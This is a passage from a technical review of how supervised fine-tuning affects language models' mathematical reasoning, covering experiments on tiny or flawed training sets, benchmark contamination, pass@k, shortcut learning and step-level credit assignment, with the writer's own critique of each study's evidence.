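Changing the teacher had a similar effect, even though all the teachers supplied correct, well-formatted solutions. Ten solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the score only to 61.2%, and ten from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, lowered it to 42.6%. R1 writes long, wandering solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that with so few examples, a student learns best from a teacher whose style is close to its own.

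Using 2,500 examples per test from the original teacher instead of ten did not raise the average over four tests, which went from 65.3% to 64.2%. The team takes this as a sign that learning the format saturates quickly. But the teacher averaged only 66.8% on those tests, so a student copying it had little room to improve.

### Weaker and stronger base models

If SFT mainly brings out existing ability, it should help most when a model has a lot of ability it does not yet show. Yang and colleagues gave other base models the same kind of ten-example training, and the results on MATH-500 varied widely.

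| Base model | Before | After ten examples | Developer's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 69.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 79.4% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 12.4% | 12.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 16.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 50.8% |

Yang and colleagues argue that the weaker models had too little latent ability for the training to bring out, while the largest Qwen model already wrote its solutions in roughly the right form. That is plausible, but they also trained only the models above 7B with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. This lighter training may be one reason the 70B Llama model's performance barely changed.

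The smaller Llama model's results are a more serious problem for the claim. Ten examples brought it to 16.4%, while supervised fine-tuning on OpenMathInstruct-2 brought the same base model to 67.8% on the full MATH test. Either ten examples were too few to teach this model the format, or the larger dataset taught it a lot of mathematics.

### Wrong solutions in a familiar style

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that a model sometimes learns more from another model's mistakes than from a person's correct work. This might be expected if the match between teacher and student matters as much as Yang's team suggests. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, write 64 solutions to each MATH training problem, and kept one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer where possible. They then fine-tuned smaller base models on the solutions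 with right answers, those with wrong answers, or the dataset's human-written solutions.

When trained on the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH-500, compared with 19% for the wrong synthetic solutions and 23% for the right synthetic ones. The wrong solutions' two-point advantage over the human ones is about ten problems. The advantage was much larger on GSM8K, where each training set had only 594 solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 29% with human solutions, 40% with wrong synthetic ones and 38% with right synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 59% and 58%, respectively. All these figures are the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

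With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B solved 19%, exactly what each scored after SFT on the human solutions. Training on thousands of human solutions therefore helped these two models no more than a short demonstration of the format did. OpenMathInstruct-2 probably taught Llama-3.1-8B more than how to lay out an answer, because the model scored almost 50 points higher after training on it than it did with the four examples alone.

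Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of the wrong solutions. One is that text from a related model is close to what the student would write, which makes it easier to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the synthetic ones. To test this, they had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%. It raised Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, three points more than the right synthetic solutions achieved.

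The paraphrases may have helped partly for reasons other than being closer to what the model expects. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases could easily have been better in other ways too, such as having clearer steps.

The other explanation is that much of a wrong solution can still be sound, which is also the K2 Team's reason for not checking answers. The researchers read ten of the 27B model's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. For a stricter test, they had the 27B model write solutions that were bad throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the right ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 18% when a quarter of the training solutions were bad, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were.

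That last score is below the 12% the untrained model scored with no examples in its prompt. The bad solutions had the usual step-by-step form, and the student's starting loss was as low on them as on the good ones, so a familiar format did not make up for worthless mathematics. This is strong evidence that content matters, and it suggests that wrong-answer solutions help because much of their content is right.

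Correct answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, with 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, 3 × 5 + 9 works. No base model solved any of these puzzles without examples. Gemma-2-2B reached 16% after training on wrong solutions and 36% after training on correct ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. The wrong solutions all followed the rules but missed the target, so they may have taught the models how to make a legal attempt but not much about finding one that works.

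### Imitating the style of long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained some models to write much longer traces, in which the model tries an approach, backtracks and checks its work. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied how much a student model gains from the style of these traces. They examined 17,000 successful traces and identified phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". They then asked GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, to use such phrases while solving problems in four stages: framing the problem, exploring, checking and combining the results.

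This gave them about 18,000 imitation traces, which they compared with an equal number that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its natural style. Both sets contained only traces with correct answers. The students were three models that their developers had instruction-tuned, so they could already answer a question in steps. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 36.4% to 68.4% with R1's traces and to 64.2% with the imitations. In the same order, Ministral 8B rose from 52.8% to 78.2% and 77.0%, and Qwen2.5 32B from 76.8% to 89.0% and 83.4%.

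On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved five when it followed the template, and the Qwen student trained on its traces solved 14. The student can't have acquired all of that ability by copying GPT-4o, although the training set was better than GPT-4o's average output because the researchers had discarded its failures. More likely, writing at length with frequent checks let the student make better use of abilities it already had.

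Lippmann and Yang also had another model alter the imitation traces so that they ended in wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B reached 48.2% when trained on these altered traces, keeping 12 of the 28 points it had gained from the unaltered imitations. It reached 40.6% when trained only on questions and right answers. The wrong endings therefore reduced the gain, but training on the altered traces still worked better than training on right answers alone. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone is enough, because the reasoning in the altered traces is still correct until the answer.

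### Disrupting structure or content

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the structure of long traces from their content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Qwen model, and repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests. Two of these tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

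| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

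Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does, but the collapse when 100% of the digits are replaced shows that the digits do matter. Simple arithmetic may explain why replacing 70% did much less harm, even though the resulting traces contain statements as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3. If a random 70% of digits are replaced with digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears in its place 37% of the time, and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. The training loss therefore still favours the correct digit, whereas at 100% all ten digits are equally likely. The experiment shows that SFT tolerates a lot of random noise, but not that the model ignores the numbers.

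The changes to structure also altered content, since a step from a geometry problem makes no sense anywhere in a counting problem. Shuffling is a cleaner test because every step stays with its own problem, and it removed most of the gain. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", imitating the style of checking before there was anything to check. Together with the results from mismatched solutions in Yang's experiment, this suggests that a student model needs steps that follow from one another and concern the problem at hand. Li's team later published the study as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, dropping the original title's claim that structure, not content, is what matters.

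The gain also depended on the kind of step-by-step solution. Training the same model on short human-style solutions from the NuminaMath collection lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on the long traces instead raised the score to 89.2% and the average answer length from 684 tokens to 3,972. The model already wrote in steps, so learning to do so can't explain this improvement. Learning to write longer solutions might, though Yu and colleagues warn that longer traces usually differ from short ones in several other ways, including their structure and the model that wrote them.

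### Had the models already seen the tests?

Most of the large gains from tiny or damaged training sets come from Qwen2.5 models. These models may have already had more ability than others for training to bring out, but they may also have memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the beginning of each MATH-500 problem. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

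Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered two correctly. This difference is hard to explain unless Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500 in training. The longer preprint, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), reports the same signs in the newer Qwen3 family, with Qwen3-14B-Base completing 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions from the same prompts.

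Wu and colleagues investigated whether memorization could also explain why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when RL rewarded answers at random, as other researchers had found. Wu's team reproduced the improvement with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or no benefit. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any improvement has to come from something already in the model.

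The team wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate problems that no model could have memorised. It builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Many answers are long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. The team trained models on 700 problems of a given length and tested them on 300 others.

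With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems, and its average reward rose above its best from 16 attempts per problem before training. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed. If random rewards worked by releasing a general mathematical ability, they should have helped on these problems too. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers on MATH-500.

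They also propose a mechanism. The RL algorithm they used stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value. If the old probability was 0.5, the limit is 0.6. If it was 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm never stops raising it. Even random rewards then tend to strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, including memorised answers.

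These experiments used RL, so they don't directly show what happens in SFT. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways other than novelty, and random rewards might have brought out some existing skill that helps only with the latter. But a simpler finding from the same study is directly relevant to the ten-example experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when the researchers wrapped each question in the model's official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and 72.2% when they left the template out.

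Yang's starting score of 54.2% is much closer to the lower figure. If 72.2% is the fairer starting point, ten examples added nine points instead of 27, and the other 18 only made up for an unsuitable prompt. Yang's own baselines vary similarly. The untrained model scored 21.6% on College Math in the main experiment and 37.5% in a side experiment. This supports the view that much of the measured gain came from learning the format, but it also means that the model's hidden ability was easier to bring out than it seemed. Some of that ability may have been memory of the test.

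Contamination can't explain all of the gains, because Gemma, Llama and Ministral models also learned from solutions with wrong answers, and Llama-3.1-8B showed few signs of having memorised MATH-500. Qwen models produced the most dramatic results, but they aren't the only evidence that training releases ability a model already has.

### Telling released ability from new ability

One way to look for hidden ability is to let a model try each problem many times, as Munjal's team did. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent solutions is right. If a single solution has probability *p* of being right, then:

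$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, is 63%. If the true probability is zero, more attempts won't help. If a tuned model does much better than its base model on one attempt but no better on several hundred, training has made solutions the base model could already produce more frequent. If the tuned model stays ahead as the number of attempts grows, it is probably solving problems the base model can't.

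Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. After SFT on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did about as well in one attempt as the original model did when a checker picked the best of somewhere between 2 and 16 attempts. Models that gained little from many attempts also gained little from SFT. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and training on the long traces barely helped it. These results fit the idea that SFT makes existing ability more reliable. But similar scores don't show that the two models solved the same problems, and the original model's score was still rising at 128 attempts.

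Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about SFT. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) counts the distinct solution paths that models produce before and after each kind of training, and reports that SFT widens the range while RL narrows it. Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that SFT can increase the number of problems a model can solve. That is plausible, because a teacher's traces can contain methods that the student would never have sampled, whereas RL on a model's own solutions can only reward methods the model has already produced.

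The pattern reversed when Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models to use tools over several rounds of interaction in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. The RL model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, while SFT on matched data reduced the range of multi-part tasks that the model could solve. Because both methods used the same data, they attribute the difference to the model's own exploration during RL.

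Even with RL, the result depends on the kind of task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL widened the range of Zebra puzzles a model could solve. These logic problems are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining data. The paper also found that pass@*k* changes with model size and with the settings that control how randomly a model samples, and it advises caution in treating the measure as a model's true limit.

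Pass@*k* has two further weaknesses as evidence of ability. First, a model can succeed by lucky guessing, as may have happened on MedCalc. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Second, a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a base model nearly always has some chance of producing a correct solution. If training raises that chance from one in a billion to one in two, it would be technically defensible but not very informative to say that training released an existing ability.

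A convincing test of new ability would therefore use problems written after the base model was trained and give the base model the prompt that works best for it. It would count only solutions with valid steps and include models from outside the Qwen family. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose MATH score rose sharply after SFT on OpenMathInstruct-2, such a test could show how many of the newly solved problems the base model could already solve in a few hundred tries.

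## How do shortcuts get into a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning can add to a model's knowledge and still teach it shortcuts. Because SFT rewards only predicting the teacher's tokens, a student can learn shortcuts from the wording of the problems or the steps of the solutions. Filtering on final answers won't catch the shortcuts in the steps.

### A keyword that is right 95% of the time

Here is an invented example. A teacher model writes 1,000 word problems, half of which need addition and half subtraction. In 950 of them a keyword matches the right operation, with "altogether" marking addition and "left" marking subtraction. The other 50 are problems like "Olivia has $8 left after spending $15. How much did she have at first?", where the keyword suggests subtraction but the answer requires addition. A student that follows the keyword and makes no arithmetic errors would get these scores:

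| Test problems | Keyword matches the operation | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 95% of the time | 95% |
| Keyword equally common with either operation | 50% of the time | 50% |
| Keyword always appears with the wrong operation | Never | Close to 0% |

Learning the proper method would lower this student's training loss only a little further. A student that guesses between the two operations gives each a probability of 0.5, which produces a loss of 0.69 at the token that names the operation. A student that gives the keyword's operation a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 there, so the keyword alone removes 71% of the loss. Over several passes through the data, the student could remove the rest by memorising the 50 exceptions. A larger set with the same mixture would make the exceptions harder to memorise, but the keyword would still be right 95%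 of the time.

### Does synthetic data strengthen a bad rule?

A teacher model that relies on a shortcut might write examples in which the shortcut works unusually often, so a student trained on them could rely on it even more. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on this task tend to label the second sentence as following from the first if all its words appear in the first. Given "The judge thanked the lawyer", a model using this shortcut would wrongly accept "The lawyer thanked the judge".

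The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B as a classifier on MultiNLI, a general collection of such sentence pairs, and fine-tuned another copy to write new pairs. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs. They expected its accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, a test designed to expose the word-overlap rule and two related ones.

The prediction mostly failed. The six starting classifiers had trained on between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI pairs, and only the one trained on 20,000 clearly followed the predicted pattern. The one trained on 391,722 also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. Further training on original pairs usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than further training on synthetic pairs. The synthetic data was therefore somewhat worse, but it did not reliably strengthen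 the rule.

This may be because complete word overlap was more common in the paper's synthetic pairs (1.5%) than in the original ones (0.6%). The synthetic data gave the classifier more chances to use the rule but hardly made the rule more reliable, since the second sentence followed from the first in 92% of the synthetic pairs with complete overlap and 90% of the original ones. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs in which overlap always meant that the second sentence followed, the classifier's accuracy on cases that break the rule fell towards zero, as in the last row of the invented table.

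The experiment used one small model as both teacher and student, so it can't show what a student would learn from a much stronger teacher.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading features in 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on GSM8K problems and on questions about a passage of text. The table gives average accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

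| Planted feature | In 10% of examples | In 90% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: solution contains "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics: answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Passage questions: answer contains a date | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Passage questions: answer comes from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% | 32.0% |
| Passage questions: response is always "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% |

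Features do damage when they let a model skip some of the work. If "no answer" is the correct response to 90% of the questions, a model can predict most responses without reading the passage, and the 70B model's accuracy fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%. By contrast, a model that has to include the word "the" in its solution still needs the right numbers. In the published example of a restricted answer, the team kept the original problem, whose answer was 20, and added an instruction to divide by 20, so the student still had to work through the whole problem.

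Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT is more prone to shortcuts in mathematics than two methods that train on pairs of better and worse responses. Those two methods scored between 75% and 81%. But SFT was already far behind when only 10% of the examples had the planted feature, and its scores did not fall when that share rose to 90%, so something other than the planted features must explain most of the gap.

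### What a filter on final answers lets through

The solutions in a training set can contain bad rules even when the problems are sound. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that had correct answers. Automatic judges make mistakes, but human readers have found the same problem.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read solutions from a 4B Qwen3 model that reached the correct answer. The model had been trained with RL that rewarded only the final answer, the same test an answer filter applies. They sorted 131 flaws into six types.

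| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a rule's conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Checking *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the correct value after a derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
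| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

Most of these habits would give wrong answers on other problems. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. A student model that learns from the 16/64 solution gets no sign that the method is wrong.

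Miracle steps may come from memorized answers. When the team made the model answer without any working and took its 64 most likely answers, these included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between these rates is uncertain. But on each of four tests, including the AIME, the 64 answers included the correct one for at least 33% of problems, while 64 random guesses at an AIME answer would include it 6% of the time. A model that has partly memorized an answer can write a broken derivation that ends with the right number and passes the filter.

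Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check in RL with a model that graded each whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71%. The trained model found a soundly derived answer to 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems when allowed 1,024 attempts at each, compared with 26.7% after ordinary RL.

### How correct solutions teach bad steps

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how such solutions affect the model trained on them. The team used GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, and fine-tuned the base models DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on them. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem. For each problem, the team kept up to four different solutions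 with the right answer, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those.

Training on these self-written solutions worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems. The solutions were also more predictable to the base model than those written by stronger models, which fits the earlier evidence that a student model learns well from text close to its own style. But when the team kept adding self-written solutions for the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems, accuracy on MATH stopped improving and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

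Their explanation starts with solutions like this one. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model correctly adds 15 and 30 to get 45. It then writes that the total Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200, but never uses the 200. It halves 100 to get 50, subtracts 45, and reaches the right answer, 5.

SFT on this solution makes the student more likely to write the useless line and to follow it with the correct next line, so the student learns the 200 as a normal step toward the answer. Researchers in imitation learning call this causal confusion. On a new problem, the student may write a similar line and continue from the wrong number.

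To test the explanation, Setlur and colleagues found steps after which the model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted them at random into its correct solutions without changing the final answers. A student trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals and often produced such steps itself. So bad steps can do harm even in solutions that end correctly. The experiment doesn't prove that they caused the earlier decline on GSM8K, because long training on a narrow set of questions can also reduce accuracy, as Hosseini's team found with Gemma2-27B.

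### Giving each step its own credit

An answer check gives one verdict on a whole solution. Setlur and colleagues instead estimated the value of each step by letting the model continue from that point many times. If *Q* is the probability that the model reaches the right answer from a partial solution, the advantage of step *i* is the change that the step makes to it:

$$A_i = Q(x, y_1, \dots, y_i) - Q(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

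Here *x* is the problem and *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>i</sub>* are the steps so far. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time when it continues from just before the step with Betty's 200, but only 30% of the time when it continues from just after it. The step's advantage is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. In the real solution, the spurious step could be identified by its low advantage.

The team used these estimates to train on wrong solutions. SFT on a wrong solution would make all of it more likely, so they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones brought no improvement over SFT. This pairing penalises every step of a wrong solution, even if five steps are good and only one is bad.

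They therefore cut each wrong solution off at its first bad step. To find that step, they had the model complete the solution five times from every point and looked, roughly, for the first step after which all five completions failed. DPO with these shortened solutions matched SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems, on both GSM8K and MATH. They also proved that an idealised version of this training is equivalent to a form of RL that weights each step by its advantage. Also penalising low-value steps in correct solutions, such as Betty's 200, further reduced errors on MATH.

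An eightfold saving in data is a smaller gain in accuracy than it sounds. In the team's fit, the error rate after SFT falls in proportion to *D*<sup>−0.15</sup> on GSM8K and *D*<sup>−0.05</sup> on MATH, where *D* is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times as much data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method reduces the number of problems needed from stronger models, but it doesn't save computing time. For each problem, the team used eight wrong solutions, and checking them takes 240 completions if each solution has six steps.

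Another limitation is that the estimates reveal steps that hurt a particular model, which aren't always the invalid ones. If a model has trained on Betty's problem until it always recovers from the 200, every completion succeeds and the step looks harmless. Setlur and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter model, and 30,000 program-generated graphs. Each graph had two paths leading out from a centre, and the model had to write the path to a given end point. The only hard choice was the first node after the centre, and the model memorised it for each training graph during SFT. Per-step training greatly reduced test errors when it began after 60 or 200 rounds of SFT. When it began after 580 rounds, it no longer helped, because the model reproduced its memorised choices so well that no step looked bad.

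### Theorems without their conditions

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame ordinary SFT for two errors. In the first, which they call premise oversight, a model uses a rule without checking its conditions, which is also the most common flaw in Mang's count. In the second, conclusion misassignment, a model picks the right theorem but attaches its conclusion to the wrong object.

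Researchers tested for premise oversight by asking models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle with a given angle *B*, then subtracting the probability of "No" from the probability of "Yes". The answer should be yes only at 90°. Models often favoured yes at other angles, especially when the question contained the misleading words "right angle".

The example for the other error is a circle with centre *O*, a diameter *AC*, a point *B* on the circle, and a tangent *AP* at *A*. Of the angles in question, only *OAP* and *ABC* are right angles, but models also assigned 90° to angles such as *BAP*, apparently because the words "tangent" and "circle" often appear near mentions of right angles. Ordinary SFT made this worse.

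The proposed remedy, Theorem-SFT, trains models on theorem statements instead of solved problems. Some entries give a theorem's conditions, the role of each object in it, and a counterexample where a condition fails. Others chain several theorems. The table compares the two kinds of training on instruction-tuned models.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT | Theorem-SFT, MLP layers only |
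|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM1k | 56.3% | 39.0% | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LiveBench mathematics | 35.6% | 45.4% | 42.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B, LiveBench mathematics | 39.7% | 31.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

Theorem-SFT usually outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but the two training sets differ in more than the presence of theorems. Both derive from the training problems in MATH and GeoQA, a geometry collection. The ordinary set apparently keeps the collections' own solutions, which in MATH are human-written, while an unnamed language model wrote the theorem entries. The sets therefore differ in author and style, and earlier experiments found that Llama models often learn less from human solutions than from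 a model's. The theorem entries could also add knowledge that the original solutions lacked, although Peng and colleagues describe the two sets as sharing the same source of knowledge. Their prompt gave the model only a theorem's name and asked for its conditions, a counterexample and at least two worked examples.

Some of the damage from ordinary SFT may also have little to do with theorems. On Omni-Math, the 3B model's average answer grew from 463 to 1,504 tokens after ordinary SFT, while its score fell from 11.6% to 5.2%. Human solutions in MATH are much shorter than 1,504 tokens, so the model may often have failed to stop. The starting score is also uncertain, because Lippmann and Yang measured 36.4% on MATH-500 for the same model before further training, only three points below its score here after Theorem-SFT.

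The error counts give limited support to the proposed mechanism, because Theorem-SFT raised accuracy by almost nine points but only slightly reduced the errors it was meant to prevent. Per 100 answers on MATH-500, the 3B model made 45.4 premise errors before training, 48.0 after ordinary SFT and 43.0 after Theorem-SFT. It made 46.8 misassignment errors before training, 58.6 after ordinary SFT and 42.2 after Theorem-SFT.

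The theorem entries themselves contain such errors. In one sample, *D* lies on side *BC* of a triangle and the line *BD* is said to bisect the angle at *B*, which is impossible because *BD* runs along one side of that angle. The sample's conclusion is then that the angle at *A* is halved, rather than the angle at *B*.

One of the correct answers in the paper's own examples also depends on a miracle step. Asked to solve (*x* − 3)³ + (*x* − 7)³ = (2*x* − 10)³, a model trained on theorems expands the right side incorrectly and gets 6*x*³ − 90*x*² + 226*x* − 630 = 0. It then declares 5 a root, although the left side equals −1000 at *x* = 5, and factorises as if the *x* term were the correct 426*x*, which gives the right roots, 3, 5 and 7.

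For the last column of the table, Peng and colleagues trained only the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. This worked nearly as well as training all layers, which they take as a sign that MLP layers store the theorems. They did not try training just the attention layers, which move information between positions, so the result shows that changing the MLP layers is enough but not that it is necessary.

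### Quick methods that are valid

Some quick methods are valid reasoning, not harmful shortcuts. To multiply 98 by 34, a person can take 34 × 100 = 3,400 and subtract 34 × 2 = 68 to get 3,332, which works because 98 is 100 − 2. A model that subtracted 68 from 3,400 whenever it saw a product with 34 would be using a spurious rule, even though its steps on this problem would be the same.

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice problems built around this distinction. Each problem with a quick method has a control in the same format whose numbers are meant to rule the method out. For example, the control for 98 × 34 is 47 × 40. A model that has learned why the quick method works should use it on the first problem but not on the second.

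A prompt encouraging intuition and easy calculation led Qwen3-8B to use quick methods on 86% of the four-digit problems suited to them and 88% of the controls. Its accuracy hardly changed on the suitable problems, going from 74% to 72%, but fell from 65% to 53% on the controls. This resembles premise oversight, since the model applied valid methods whether or not they suited the problem.

Other results are harder to interpret because some of the controls can also be solved quickly. When asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make a problem much faster to solve, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B answered yes for every control. That is reasonable for 47 × 40, which is 47 × 4 = 188 with a zero added. Options can also be eliminated for 33 × 87, although that control was meant to prevent it. The product must end in 1, which leaves 3,031 and 2,871, and it must be less than 33 × 90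 = 2,970. On eight-digit problems, the same prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the controls from 65% to 83%, slightly more than its gain on the suitable problems.

Zhuang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on quick solutions that GPT-5.1 had written to 500 MATH problems. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-8B's use of quick methods rose from 10.0% to 11.5% of answers, and its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.0%, or three problems out of 200. The 8B Llama model's use of quick methods fell from 5.5% to 3.5%. With the prompt for easy calculation, the Llama model's use rose from 44.5% to 57.5%, but it rose just as much after fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions, and accuracy stayed below 20% in both cases. The team tested the fine-tuned models on MATH and seven general tests but not on the matched problems, so it is unclear whether the training affected their ability to tell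 when a quick method applies.

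## Does training on examples of a rule teach the rule?

Ordinary mathematics problems can't easily show whether SFT taught a model a rule, because the model may have learned the rule before fine-tuning. Four groups of researchers avoided this problem by using rules that a program can apply exactly and that the models had either never seen or could not yet apply. The fine-tuned models applied the rule to problems unlike those in their training data in two of the experiments, but mostly failed to do so in the other two.

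### Knights and knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from a statement by each person. Each puzzle has two to eight people and exactly one solution, and the program writes out the steps to reach it. The program can also change a puzzle slightly, so that the answer is different but the difficulty stays about the same.

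| | Original puzzle | Changed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver | "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave." | "I am a knight and Jacob is a knight." |
| Jacob | "Oliver is a knight if and only if I am." | "Oliver is a knight if and only if I am." |
| Answer | Oliver is a knight, Jacob is a knave | Both are knights |

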